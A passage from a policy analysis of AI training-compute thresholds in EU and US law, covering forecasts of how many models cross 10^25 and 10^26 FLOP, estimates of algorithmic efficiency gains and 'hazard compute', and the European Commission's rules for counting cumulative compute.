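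They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes. They assumed that the largest run would take between 5% and 50% of the year's total, and that the rest would follow the pattern of 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the largest run used roughly 90% of all training compute. They drew individual models at random until the compute in each size range ran out, and repeated the process 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs. The table gives the median number of models above each line, with the 90% interval in brackets.

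| Line (FLOP) | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 23 (18–27) | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 | 0 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 | 0 | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

The number of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP grows faster each year, with median additions of 22, 32, 40 and 48. The number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest training run stays at about 15 a year, so the acceleration comes from the threshold staying fixed while the largest runs grow further beyond it.

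The forecast for 10^25 has held up well so far. The midpoint between its medians for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025 is 34 models, and Epoch found 33 by mid-2025. This is better evidence than the paper's own check. The method reproduced the counts for 2020 to 2023 within its 90% intervals, but Kumar and Manning had fitted it to data from those same years.

The forecast for 10^26 looks too high. The three models that CSIS reported in May 2026 would be at the bottom of the range for the end of 2025, and the range for the end of 2026 starts at 12. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) also seems to project too many. Its median projection was about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with about 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one.

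Secrecy probably explains some of the gap, but some companies also seem to have chosen smaller training runs than the forecasters expected. According to the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic has stated that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP. The first reply to the post points out that the company's largest models could have used more. If other developers also chose smaller runs, models have been accumulating between the two lines rather than above the higher one.

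The forecasts could also be too low, especially for 10^25. Both use Epoch's database of "notable" models, which leaves out many that are not widely used, highly cited or expensive to train. The database is fairly complete near the frontier but much less complete for models trained with less compute. When Epoch made its projection, it knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP and considered only 156 of them notable. As the largest runs move further above 10^25, a growing share of the models over that line will probably be obscure ones that nobody has counted.

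More models would cross the line even if investment stopped growing. In Epoch's conservative scenario, companies finish the data centres already under construction and then stop increasing their spending, and only about three models a year use nearly as much compute as the largest training run. The number of models above 10^26 FLOP still reaches 61 by 2030, compared with 235 in the median scenario and 528 in the aggressive one.

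### The EU's review of its line

The Commission can change the line without new legislation by adopting a delegated act. The European Parliament and the national governments then normally have three months to object.

Pressure to use this power began before the rules applied. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in July 2025 that France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision and a rebuttal mechanism. Providers can already contest the presumption, so the experts probably wanted a fuller procedure. The Commission planned to brief national governments that September. It preferred to handle the threshold separately from its wider effort to simplify EU digital rules, which led to this year's amendments to the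 Act.

The review then moved slowly. An internal Commission note from early 2026 put it among the year's priorities for the Act, ahead of work on the criteria for systemic risk, the other grounds for placing models in the top tier, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission had still not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models were about to pass the line. In June the Commission's AI Office published guidance on the existing rule, including answers on how the compute line relates to systemic risk, as *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* reported. Enforcement began in August with the line at 10^25, where it appears to remain in December 2026.

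Leaving the threshold fixed strains the regulator as well as the companies. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff shortly before enforcement started, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is about one person for each model on Epoch's mid-2025 list. With the same staff, Kumar and Manning's median estimate for the end of 2028 would mean one person for every four or five models, though not all of them would be on the EU market. Each evaluator would also spend more time on models far from the frontier.

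### What a higher line would change

The obvious choice for a new EU threshold is 10^26 FLOP, which Erben and colleagues recommended in their study for the Commission. This would set the threshold at a fifth of the compute used in the largest known training run, the same fraction as in 2023. In the United States, where the state laws already use 10^26, people disagree about whether to lower the threshold to 10^25.

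Of the 25 models on Epoch's list with a numerical estimate, 23 would lose the presumption of systemic risk. They include every listed model from Meta, Nvidia, ByteDance, Huawei and Mistral. Mistral, with models at about 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25, is the only European developer on the list, which probably explains much of France's interest. Most of the released models are now old, and there is little reason to think GPT-4 or the first Mistral Large still matches the most advanced models.

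Raising the line to 10^26 would give only temporary relief. By Kumar and Manning's median forecasts, doing so at the end of 2026 would cut the number of models above the line from 77 to 24, but the number would be back up to 81 by the end of 2028. Since the count above 10^26 has so far been well below their forecast, the relief might last somewhat longer than two years, but the Commission would eventually have to raise the line again. If training runs grow fivefold a year, it would have to raise the line tenfold every 17 months to keep it at a constant fraction of their compute.

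A compute line lets a developer know before a training run whether the law will apply, and frequent changes would give up part of that advantage. If the line may move during the run, the developer can't be sure whether it needs to hire evaluators or tighten security. A company just above the line would have a reason to delay compliance work in the hope that the next revision exempts it. If it did, a competitor that had already done the work would have paid for nothing. Bertuzzi calls this an early test of how the Act's adaptability fits with legal predictability. The Commission could remove most of the uncertainty by announcing a schedule of increases, but it would then be committing to numbers based on a growth rate that may already have changed.

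A higher line could also drop models that belong in the top tier. GPT-4 is old enough to drop, but Anthropic says that some of the models it trained this year with no more than 10^26 FLOP pushed the frontier of capabilities. If the line were raised to 10^26, the presumption would no longer cover those models, and the Commission would have to designate them individually to keep them there.

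## How better algorithms bring dangerous abilities below the line

Growing budgets push more models over a fixed legal line, while better algorithms let developers reach a given ability with fewer operations. Because the line depends only on the number of operations, the models just below it get more able every year.

### Effective compute and hazard compute

Researchers usually describe this gain in terms of effective compute, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If methods are three times as efficient as a year ago, a run of 10^26 FLOP today has an effective compute of 3 × 10^26 FLOP by last year's standard. The developer can match last year's model with a third of the operations, or use the same number and get a better model.

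Hazard compute, the least that a given dangerous ability requires, falls by the same factor. If efficiency improves by a factor of a each year, then

D(t) = D(0) / a^t

where D(0) is hazard compute today and D(t) is hazard compute after t years. Suppose an ability needs 10^26 FLOP today. At a = 3, it needs 10^26 / 27, or about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, after three years. At a = 10, it needs 10^23. By Clark's 2024 arithmetic, the cost of the run would fall from $104 million to about $3.9 million in the slower case and about $104,000 in the faster one, before any fall in the price of chips.

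The time for hazard compute to fall tenfold is ln 10 / ln a. This is also how long an ability takes to drop from the US line to the EU one. The last column below shows how long an ability would stay above the US line if it first appeared at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the size of the largest known run.

| Yearly gain (a) | Hazard compute after three years, starting from 10^26 FLOP | Time to fall tenfold | Time to fall from 5 × 10^26 to 10^26 FLOP |
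|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years | 1.5 years |
| 10 | 10^23 | 1.0 year | 0.7 years |
| 60 | 4.6 × 10^20 | 0.6 years | 0.4 years |

The bottom row's rate of 60 is hard to believe over three years. By 2029, matching a $104 million model would take only 4.6 × 10^20 FLOP, which costs about $500 at Clark's prices, so individuals could afford to train one. The rate is more plausible for a short burst.

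The formula also assumes that a stays constant and is the same for every ability, and both assumptions are probably wrong. Researchers estimate a from general tests or from prediction error, so a regulator concerned about a model's ability to help with weapons has to assume that the compute needed for that ability falls at about the average rate.

### How fast efficiency rises

Most discussions start from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, who used language models from 2012 to 2023 to fit a statistical model of how performance depends on a model's size, training data and date. They looked only at pretraining, the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They left out post-training, the later stages in which developers make the model more useful through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. They found that the compute needed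 for a given level of performance fell about threefold a year, halving roughly every eight months. With newer data included, Epoch AI gives this estimate a 95% confidence interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year, which is wide enough to contain almost every estimate since.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites two figures similar to this one, but they support it less than they seem to. One is a 2025 guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who can see private data that outsiders can't check. The other, about threefold a year, comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who took the fall in the price of reaching a given test score with openly available models and divided out the fall in hardware prices. But that figure measures the price of running a model, which can fall without training getting cheaper.

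The highest estimates come from newer models and include post-training. Aaron Scher, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), studied models from 2023 to 2025. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers have proposed an international ban on large training runs.) For each level of ability, Scher took the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model and fitted a line through them, whose slope gives the yearly gain at that level. The slopes differ a lot between levels, so the overall estimate depends on how one combines them. The median is 16-fold a year, and the mean, with weights that Scher chose by judgement, is about 60-fold.

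*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts published estimates of *a* between 3 and 60, though the top of that range depends on one choice of weights. Scher's own forecast for the following year was about 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

Scher calls this catch-up progress because it concerns abilities that some model already has. That makes it the right kind of measurement for hazard compute, which depends on how little compute someone else would need to reproduce what a leading model can do. Some readers of the post thought 60 was too high. Developers increasingly tune their models to the standard tests, and test questions leak into training data, so a small recent model may score as well as a large older one without being as useful. In reply to a similar worry, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* points to three levels of ability that don't include the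 disputed models and still show gains of 16- to 26-fold a year.

Because there are so few models at each level of performance, comparing a single pair can give an absurd rate of progress. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4, and it performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that happened every month, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year. The gap between the two models reflects the different methods the companies were using at the same time, rather than a month of progress.

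This is a problem for statistical models too. They typically assume that all developers have equally good methods at a given date, and Epoch AI reports an argument by Parker Whitfill that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than one of these models estimates. The estimate of a could also be too low if the developers with the best methods also run the largest models, because some of their advantage would then look like an effect of compute.

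| Source | What the estimate covers | Yearly gain (a) |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining only, models from 2012 to 2023 | 3 (1.5–64) |
| *The Price of Progress* | Price of running open models, after removing cheaper hardware | About 3 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Mostly pretraining, statistical model | 3 (2–40) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pretraining, three methods | 6, 10 and 20 |
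| MIRI | Most efficient models of 2023 to 2025, with post-training | 16 (median) or 60 (weighted mean) |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training, from the evidence as a whole | 10 (2–50) |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different parts of training. The figure of 3 is for pretraining alone, and the figure for all of training could be higher because post-training has improved quickly since 2023. Epoch AI reports that early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, gained about tenfold in efficiency on some science and mathematics tests. So 3 is probably too low for recent models, and 60 is probably too high for any long period. Epoch AI's guess of 10 is reasonable, though Epoch AI calls the evidence "pretty shoddy".

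### Gains that depend on the size of the run and on data

A tenfold yearly gain in efficiency would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient than OpenAI's GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. That would be odd, because the two designs are not very different, according to Epoch AI.

Gundlach and colleagues offer an explanation in *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They trained small models with older and newer methods and measured how much compute each needed to reach the same error. They compared, for example, the LSTM, a standard design for language in the mid-2010s, with the Transformer, which replaced it. The Transformer's efficiency advantage grew with compute, from 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP, the total gain from LSTMs to modern Transformers is more than 20,000-fold.

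Most of that total comes from two changes: the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Most of the other innovations they tested gave small gains that did not depend on scale and together added up to less than tenfold. Progress may therefore come largely from a few old inventions giving larger gains as runs grow, rather than from a steady flow of new ones. Over the whole period, the total works out to about 2.2-fold a year for runs of 10^23 FLOP.

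The main weakness is extrapolation from experiments that stopped at 10^18 FLOP (10^17 for LSTMs), at least five orders of magnitude below the scale of the headline result. The experiments also left out post-training, and the estimate for the effect of better data comes from earlier research.

If gains depend on scale, the simple formula for hazard compute is wrong, because the compute an ability needs falls by a larger factor at large scales than at small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. Mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model works on each token, might be 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary model at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. An ability that used to take 4 × 10^25 FLOP would then take 10^25, while one that used to take 10^20 would still take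 about 9 × 10^19. The compute needed for a dangerous ability would therefore fall quickly around the legal lines and more slowly once it was well below them. This makes it less likely that a hobbyist will soon be able to train a model with that ability, but it doesn't keep the compute needed above 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP.

Newer evidence supports the other explanation, better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a published training recipe and a public body of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models on different combinations of the two. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data made training 12 times as efficient, while six years of better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two effects multiply, the total gain is about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. That is lower than nearly all the estimates above, which would be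 expected if gains are larger in big runs. The experiment also left out post-training and anything companies keep private.

Part of the gain from data comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT with 3% of the training compute. Published compute figures normally leave out the compute used to train the larger model, so distillation looks like a roughly thirtyfold jump in efficiency.

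If data matters this much, hazard compute probably falls at different rates for different hazards. Companies spend billions of dollars on data for the tasks they most want their models to do well, including programming. As programming skill comes to require less training compute, skill at finding software flaws should too. Nobody has a commercial reason to collect good data on making pathogens, and some developers may remove it, so the compute needed for that ability could fall more slowly than average. This is a guess based on how the gains arise, and none of the estimates in the table tests it.

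### The break in OpenAI's loss curve

All of these estimates use models from before 2026, and there are signs that progress has since sped up. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published a record of how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, measured by log-perplexity, another name for the loss (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*).

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the figures two days later in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). The analysis used data for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same set of OpenAI's own code, and fitted two straight lines with a break in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast.

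This doesn't measure *a*, because loss falls with more compute as well as with better methods, and the data don't include how much compute went into each model. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the break has an ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company fixed its problems, applied the accumulated research and used computing power it already had, so the steep part of the curve would be a one-off catch-up.

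The flat part of the curve is consistent with that account. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

Loss also doesn't reflect anything that happens after pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) makes this point about Anthropic's own loss curve, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives a good example. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but they scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of capability, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. So from 2023 to 2025 the loss curve made progress look slower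 than it was. The break in 2026 is good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining got much better in a short time, but calculating a value for a from it would require knowing the compute behind each of the 13 models.

### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the company's 2026 Claude models, including some that pushed the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP. He wrote that some used considerably less than that, and that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute the company uses. According to the forum post by backslashN, he confirmed in a follow-up that the figure includes reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and warned that a 10^26 line could miss capable models. He also said that such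 a line had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside the scope of regulation.

This is the most direct evidence so far that a frontier model can fall below the US line. It comes from a company that has the records to know and made the admission against its commercial interest.

But the statement gives no figure for any individual model. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks that Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, used more than 10^26 FLOP, and that several earlier Opus models used less. The statement also covers only one year, so it shows that Anthropic's training is efficient but not how fast it is improving. Measuring the improvement would require the training compute of an older model with the same ability. Other developers may not be able to train as efficiently. McCandlish believes that Anthropic is more efficient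 than its competitors, though he can't see their data.

If outsiders have been overestimating the compute of the most efficient models, they have probably underestimated *a* too. The problem is worst for models whose compute Epoch AI infers from test scores, because this method overestimates the compute of a model that reached its score with unusually little.

Nesov also gives what amounts to an example of hazard compute. Suppose that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and that methods developed since then are about three times as efficient. A developer using those methods would need 10^26 FLOP, the US line, to build a model of the same ability today. Another year at a = 3 would reduce that to about 3 × 10^25. Both of Nesov's inputs are informed guesses, and they put the abilities of a leading 2026 model at the edge of the US rules within months of its release.

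### More developers, stronger leaders

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown distinguish two consequences of better efficiency. The access effect is that more developers can reach a given ability. The performance effect is that every developer gets more from the compute it has, so the leaders move further ahead in absolute terms.

The access effect makes a fixed line under-inclusive. When an ability first appears, only a few companies can afford it, and all of them may be above the line. As hazard compute falls, smaller developers can build models with the same ability, and once hazard compute is below the line, they can do so without being covered by the law. Epoch AI warns that soon after leading models can help novices make biological weapons, novices may be able to afford to train such models themselves.

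Because of the performance effect, models trained just below the line become more capable each year, as if their training compute had grown by a factor of a. At a = 3, a model trained with just under 10^26 FLOP in three years' time would match one trained with 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP by today's methods. At a = 10, it would match one trained with 10^29 FLOP. The leading developers can use these gains to go further above the line, as one would expect given their growing budgets. McCandlish's statement suggests that they can also advance the frontier while staying below the line, in which case it would not work even as an early warning.

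When the leaders do stay above the line, the performance effect helps to preserve that early warning, and the government gets some time to prepare defences. How much time depends on growth in both compute and efficiency. If a developer has a tenth of the leaders' compute, equally good methods and the same rate of compute growth, it reaches the leaders' present ability after ln 10 / ln(g × a) years. Here g is the yearly growth factor for training compute and a is the one for algorithmic efficiency. With g = 5, that is about ten months at a = 3 and seven months at a = 10.

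Epoch AI's *Data Insights* measured a similarly short gap in October 2026, with the best openly downloadable models six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability. This is evidence about how quickly an ability spreads, not about hazard compute, because the developers of the open models may have used a lot of compute or a little. But once a model can be downloaded, nobody needs to train another one to get the ability.

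Distillation is an exception to the usual pairing because it produces only the access effect. A developer can use it to copy an existing model with little compute, but generally can't use it to surpass that model. To the extent that recent efficiency gains come from distillation, followers benefit more than leaders, and abilities fall below the line faster than the frontier moves up.

### A fixed line or a falling one

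A government that wants its line to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability therefore has two bad options. If it leaves the line alone, the law misses more of those models each year. If it lowers the line to follow hazard compute, the law covers more and more models that lack the ability.

Barnett's *The Closing Window* concerns a much stricter regime, in which governments prohibit training above a compute line, but its reasoning about hazard compute also applies here. Barnett argues that once developers can train a catastrophically dangerous model below the line, the government must lower it. Lowering the line eventually stops working, because if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train such a model, no line could separate the dangerous runs from everything else people do with computers.

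Lowering the line causes problems well before that. Suppose an ability needs 10^26 FLOP today and the government keeps the line at hazard compute with a = 3. In three years, the line will be at 3.7 × 10^24. A model trained today with 5 × 10^24 FLOP can't have the ability, since it used a twentieth of the compute that today's methods require, but it will be above the new line. Lawmakers could exempt old models, but they would have the same problem with new ones, because hazard compute depends on the best methods that anyone has. A company whose methods are ten times less efficient could train a model in 2029 with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than five times the line, and the model would still lack the ability. At a = 10, the line would be at 10^23, a level that more than 300 models known to Epoch AI had already reached when it made its 2025 projection.

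The range of models under the law would also widen as the largest training runs grew. The largest known run uses five times as much compute as the US line today. If the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year while the line fell threefold a year, the largest run would be about 17,000 times the line after three years. If growth slowed to 2.5-fold a year, it would still be about 2,000 times the line. A rule that at first covered a handful of companies working on similar models would apply to almost everyone who trains a general-purpose model from scratch.

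This argument depends on most of these models being harmless, which is the main point one could dispute. The evidence linking general ability to particular dangers is too weak to show that a dangerous ability simply comes with general ability. If it did, most models built with up-to-date methods above the falling line would have that ability, and the law would be covering more models because more of them were dangerous. The only problem left would be the dangerous models that a fixed line misses. The link is probably looser for weapons than for hacking, where the skill is close to ordinary programming, so the falling line would be less over-inclusive for cyberattacks than for biology. It would still be over-inclusive for both, because hazard compute is a minimum and most developers won't be training at the limit of what is possible.

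The dilemma also applies only to lines meant to find dangerous models, since efficiency gains that everyone shares don't change which models are the most advanced. The EU's line would have to rise tenfold every 17 months to follow the frontier, but fall tenfold every 25 months to follow a fixed danger at a = 3. A regulator under pressure to do both may well leave the line where it is.

### Whether limits on compute would slow the algorithms

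There would be a way out if restricting compute also slowed the discovery of better methods. Researchers need computers to test their ideas, so a strict enough cap might reduce a, and hazard compute would fall more slowly. (This matters mainly for proposals to ban training above a line.)

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) was the first systematic attempt to check how much compute algorithmic innovations need. Barnett listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and added up the compute behind the experiments in each original paper. Many needed very little. The experiments in the original Transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible amount because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation and could be tested without a full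 training run.

Barnett then asked how many of these innovations would have been possible under various compute caps. Either a cap at GPT-2's training compute or a limit of eight H100 chips would have ruled out only about half of them. Barnett concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

Some of the limitations make this too optimistic about what researchers could do under a cap. The totals include only published experiments, not the failed attempts before them or later work to check that an idea holds up in large models. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale and then disappoint at large scale. The list also omits the private methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. On the other hand, researchers under a cap would use their compute more carefully and would probably look for ideas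 that work well in small models, and those ideas are the ones that lower hazard compute.

Future innovations may also need more compute than past ones. Among innovations that used a meaningful amount of compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued to 2028, a typical innovation would take about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100 chips, and Barnett thinks a cap at that level might slow progress. Such a cap would still be 10 to 100 times below the compute of the leading models of 2025.

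Barnett counts every innovation equally, whereas Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gain to two of them. Together, their results suggest that a cap would do more to stop developers from exploiting good ideas than from having them. The Transformer took little compute to invent, and its advantage over older designs became enormous only as training runs grew. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* likewise concludes from Gundlach and colleagues' paper that the apparent gains would have been much smaller without growth in compute. If so, a cap would hold back the frontier quite effectively, but it would have less effect on an ability that leading models already have, because other developers could keep applying known methods and better data to smaller runs.

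AI systems that do research could weaken a cap further. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, infers from a METR report that extra research labour, much of it from AI, has already made progress about twice as fast without running into a shortage of compute for experiments. Davidson takes this as evidence against the strongest claims that compute is a bottleneck, but thinks compute could still become one later.

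A cap at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP would have little effect on this kind of research. Half of Barnett's innovations would still have been possible under a limit thousands of times lower, at the scale of GPT-2. Developers below the cap could keep improving their methods, and hazard compute would keep falling, so a government relying on the cap to contain a particular danger would have to keep lowering it or restrict the research as well.

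## Which computation is counted

A compute threshold covers more models if the law counts more kinds of computation. Most published estimates of training compute cover only the final pretraining run, as *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out. The EU counts much more, so a model listed below 10^25 FLOP in a public database can be above that threshold under EU law.

### The Commission's two sums

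The European Commission set out the EU's counting rules in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), two weeks before the duties for these models began to apply. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The 10^25 FLOP threshold applies only to general-purpose models. The Commission treats it as a sign that a model is general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (as text or speech) or turn text into images or video. The 10^23 figure is based on a statement in the Act's preamble that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a lot of data, should count as general-purpose. To convert the parameter count into training compute, the Commission estimated the compute used to train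 eight models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters and got figures between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

The draft guidelines set the threshold at 10^22, with no condition about what the model produces, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. Removing research models trained by universities and non-profits from its examples led the Commission to raise the threshold tenfold. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models that met the final criterion, and another 126 that might.

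The indicator can be wrong in either direction, and the guidelines allow for this. A model that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, and a model below the threshold is general-purpose if it can competently do a wide range of tasks. These corrections make the rule follow generality more closely, without regard to how dangerous a model is.

The Commission counts more kinds of computation toward the 10^25 threshold than toward the 10^23 threshold. For the lower threshold, it counts only computation that directly contributes to adjusting the model's parameters. The upper threshold is based on "cumulative" compute, which generally includes all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities.

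| Computation | Counts towards 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including data the developer discards | Yes |
| Training the separate models that a developer merges into the final one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a larger model whose outputs teach this one | No |
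| Training a reward model, which grades answers during reinforcement learning | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Failed experiments that only taught the researchers something | No |

Synthetic data is text or other material that a model generates for use in training. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the Commission counts the computation for all 100, because the developer needed all of them to find those ten. The Commission doesn't count the computation for public synthetic data, because developers may not be able to tell it from other public data. Two identical models trained on the same data can therefore have different totals, depending on whether the synthetic data was public.

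The total also keeps rising after release. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of its large pretraining run as development of the same model. The provider has to estimate the total before that run, monitor it for as long as the model exists, and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the total has passed or will pass 10^25 FLOP. A provider that kept updating an old model could pass this threshold even as the model fell further behind the frontier. The provider could then argue that the model doesn't match the most advanced models, and the guidelines confirm that that standard is not a fixed level of ability. But its duties would continue while the Commission considered the argument.

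These rules appear unchanged. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law-firm update from 30 July, gives 10^23 as the current indicator, and its summary of this year's amendments to the Act mentions no change to either line or to the method of counting. (The update gives two different 2026 dates for the guidelines, but the Commission's own document is dated 18 July 2025.)

### An example near the line

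Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 13 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, pretraining takes 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP. One trillion of those tokens are private synthetic data. To get them, the developer generated 5 trillion tokens with an earlier model of the same size and kept the best fifth. At about two operations per parameter per token, generating all 5 trillion took 10^24 FLOP.

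In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model generates 2 trillion tokens of attempted solutions to problems, which takes 4 × 10^23 FLOP. Training on all of them takes another 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

| What goes into the sum | Total (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 7.8 × 10^24 | No |
| All training that adjusts parameters | 9.0 × 10^24 | No |
| The same, plus writing the attempted solutions | 9.4 × 10^24 | No |
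| The same, plus generating the synthetic data that the developer kept | 9.6 × 10^24 | No |
| The same, plus generating the discarded data (the Commission's sum) | 1.04 × 10^25 | Yes |

Every row describes the same model, and 4 trillion tokens of discarded text put it in the EU's top tier. The Commission also accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, and all five totals are within 30% of the threshold. For a model this close, the accuracy of the developer's records matters as much as the counting rule.

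The Commission's sum is a third larger than pretraining alone, so a developer whose runs grow fivefold a year would cross the threshold about two months sooner. If the later stages grew to use as much compute as pretraining, it would cross about five months sooner. Counting these stages widens coverage only modestly compared with growing budgets, but the effect could become much larger. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Working out each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and learning from it only about 10^11, so a sum limited to parameter updates would have missed more than 99% of the computation.

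California's SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, but it doesn't mention synthetic data. If every quantity in the example were ten times larger, the Commission's method would give 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP, just above California's threshold. Counting only what SB 53 lists would give 9.0 × 10^25 or 9.4 × 10^25, depending on whether generating the attempted solutions counts as part of reinforcement learning. The law wouldn't cover the model unless the state interpreted "training run" to include generating the synthetic data.

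### How well the wider sum follows danger

Counting reinforcement learning and fine-tuning is easy to defend, because they account for a growing part of what makes a model capable. But the number of operations is a poor measure of how much they change a model. When the research institute AllenAI trained its Tülu 405B model to prefer better answers, the model's average test score rose from 58.2 to 61.2. Erben and colleagues estimate that this step took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, or roughly 1/80,000 of the compute used to train the original model. Adding so little compute would rarely push a model over a legal threshold, even if the training had concerned something dangerous.

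The case for counting discarded data is weaker. Selecting the best samples probably produces a better model, so the computation used to select them is somewhat related to the model's ability. But a developer with a wasteful selection process gets a higher total without getting a better model. Erben and colleagues would have left out reusable synthetic data, because a developer can reuse it for another model as easily as human writing. They acknowledge that the Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the things to count, which left the Commission little choice.

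Merging models is the clearest case of a counting rule that widens the law's scope without tracking ability. Suppose a developer merges ten existing models, each trained separately with 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission would add these up to 2 × 10^25, twice its threshold. Erben and colleagues suggest counting only the largest model's compute when a developer combines existing models into a mixture of experts, which would give 2 × 10^24 in this example. They reason that combining models mostly draws on abilities the models already have. However, their method would miss any real gain from the combination.

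Counting more kinds of computation also makes the total harder to check. An outsider who knows a model's size and the amount of training data can estimate pretraining compute, but cannot see how much synthetic data the developer discarded. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no existing regime can independently verify such figures by technical means.

### Modifying another company's model

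Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a model it didn't develop becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the company takes on the full set of duties. Otherwise, its documentation and copyright duties cover only the modification.

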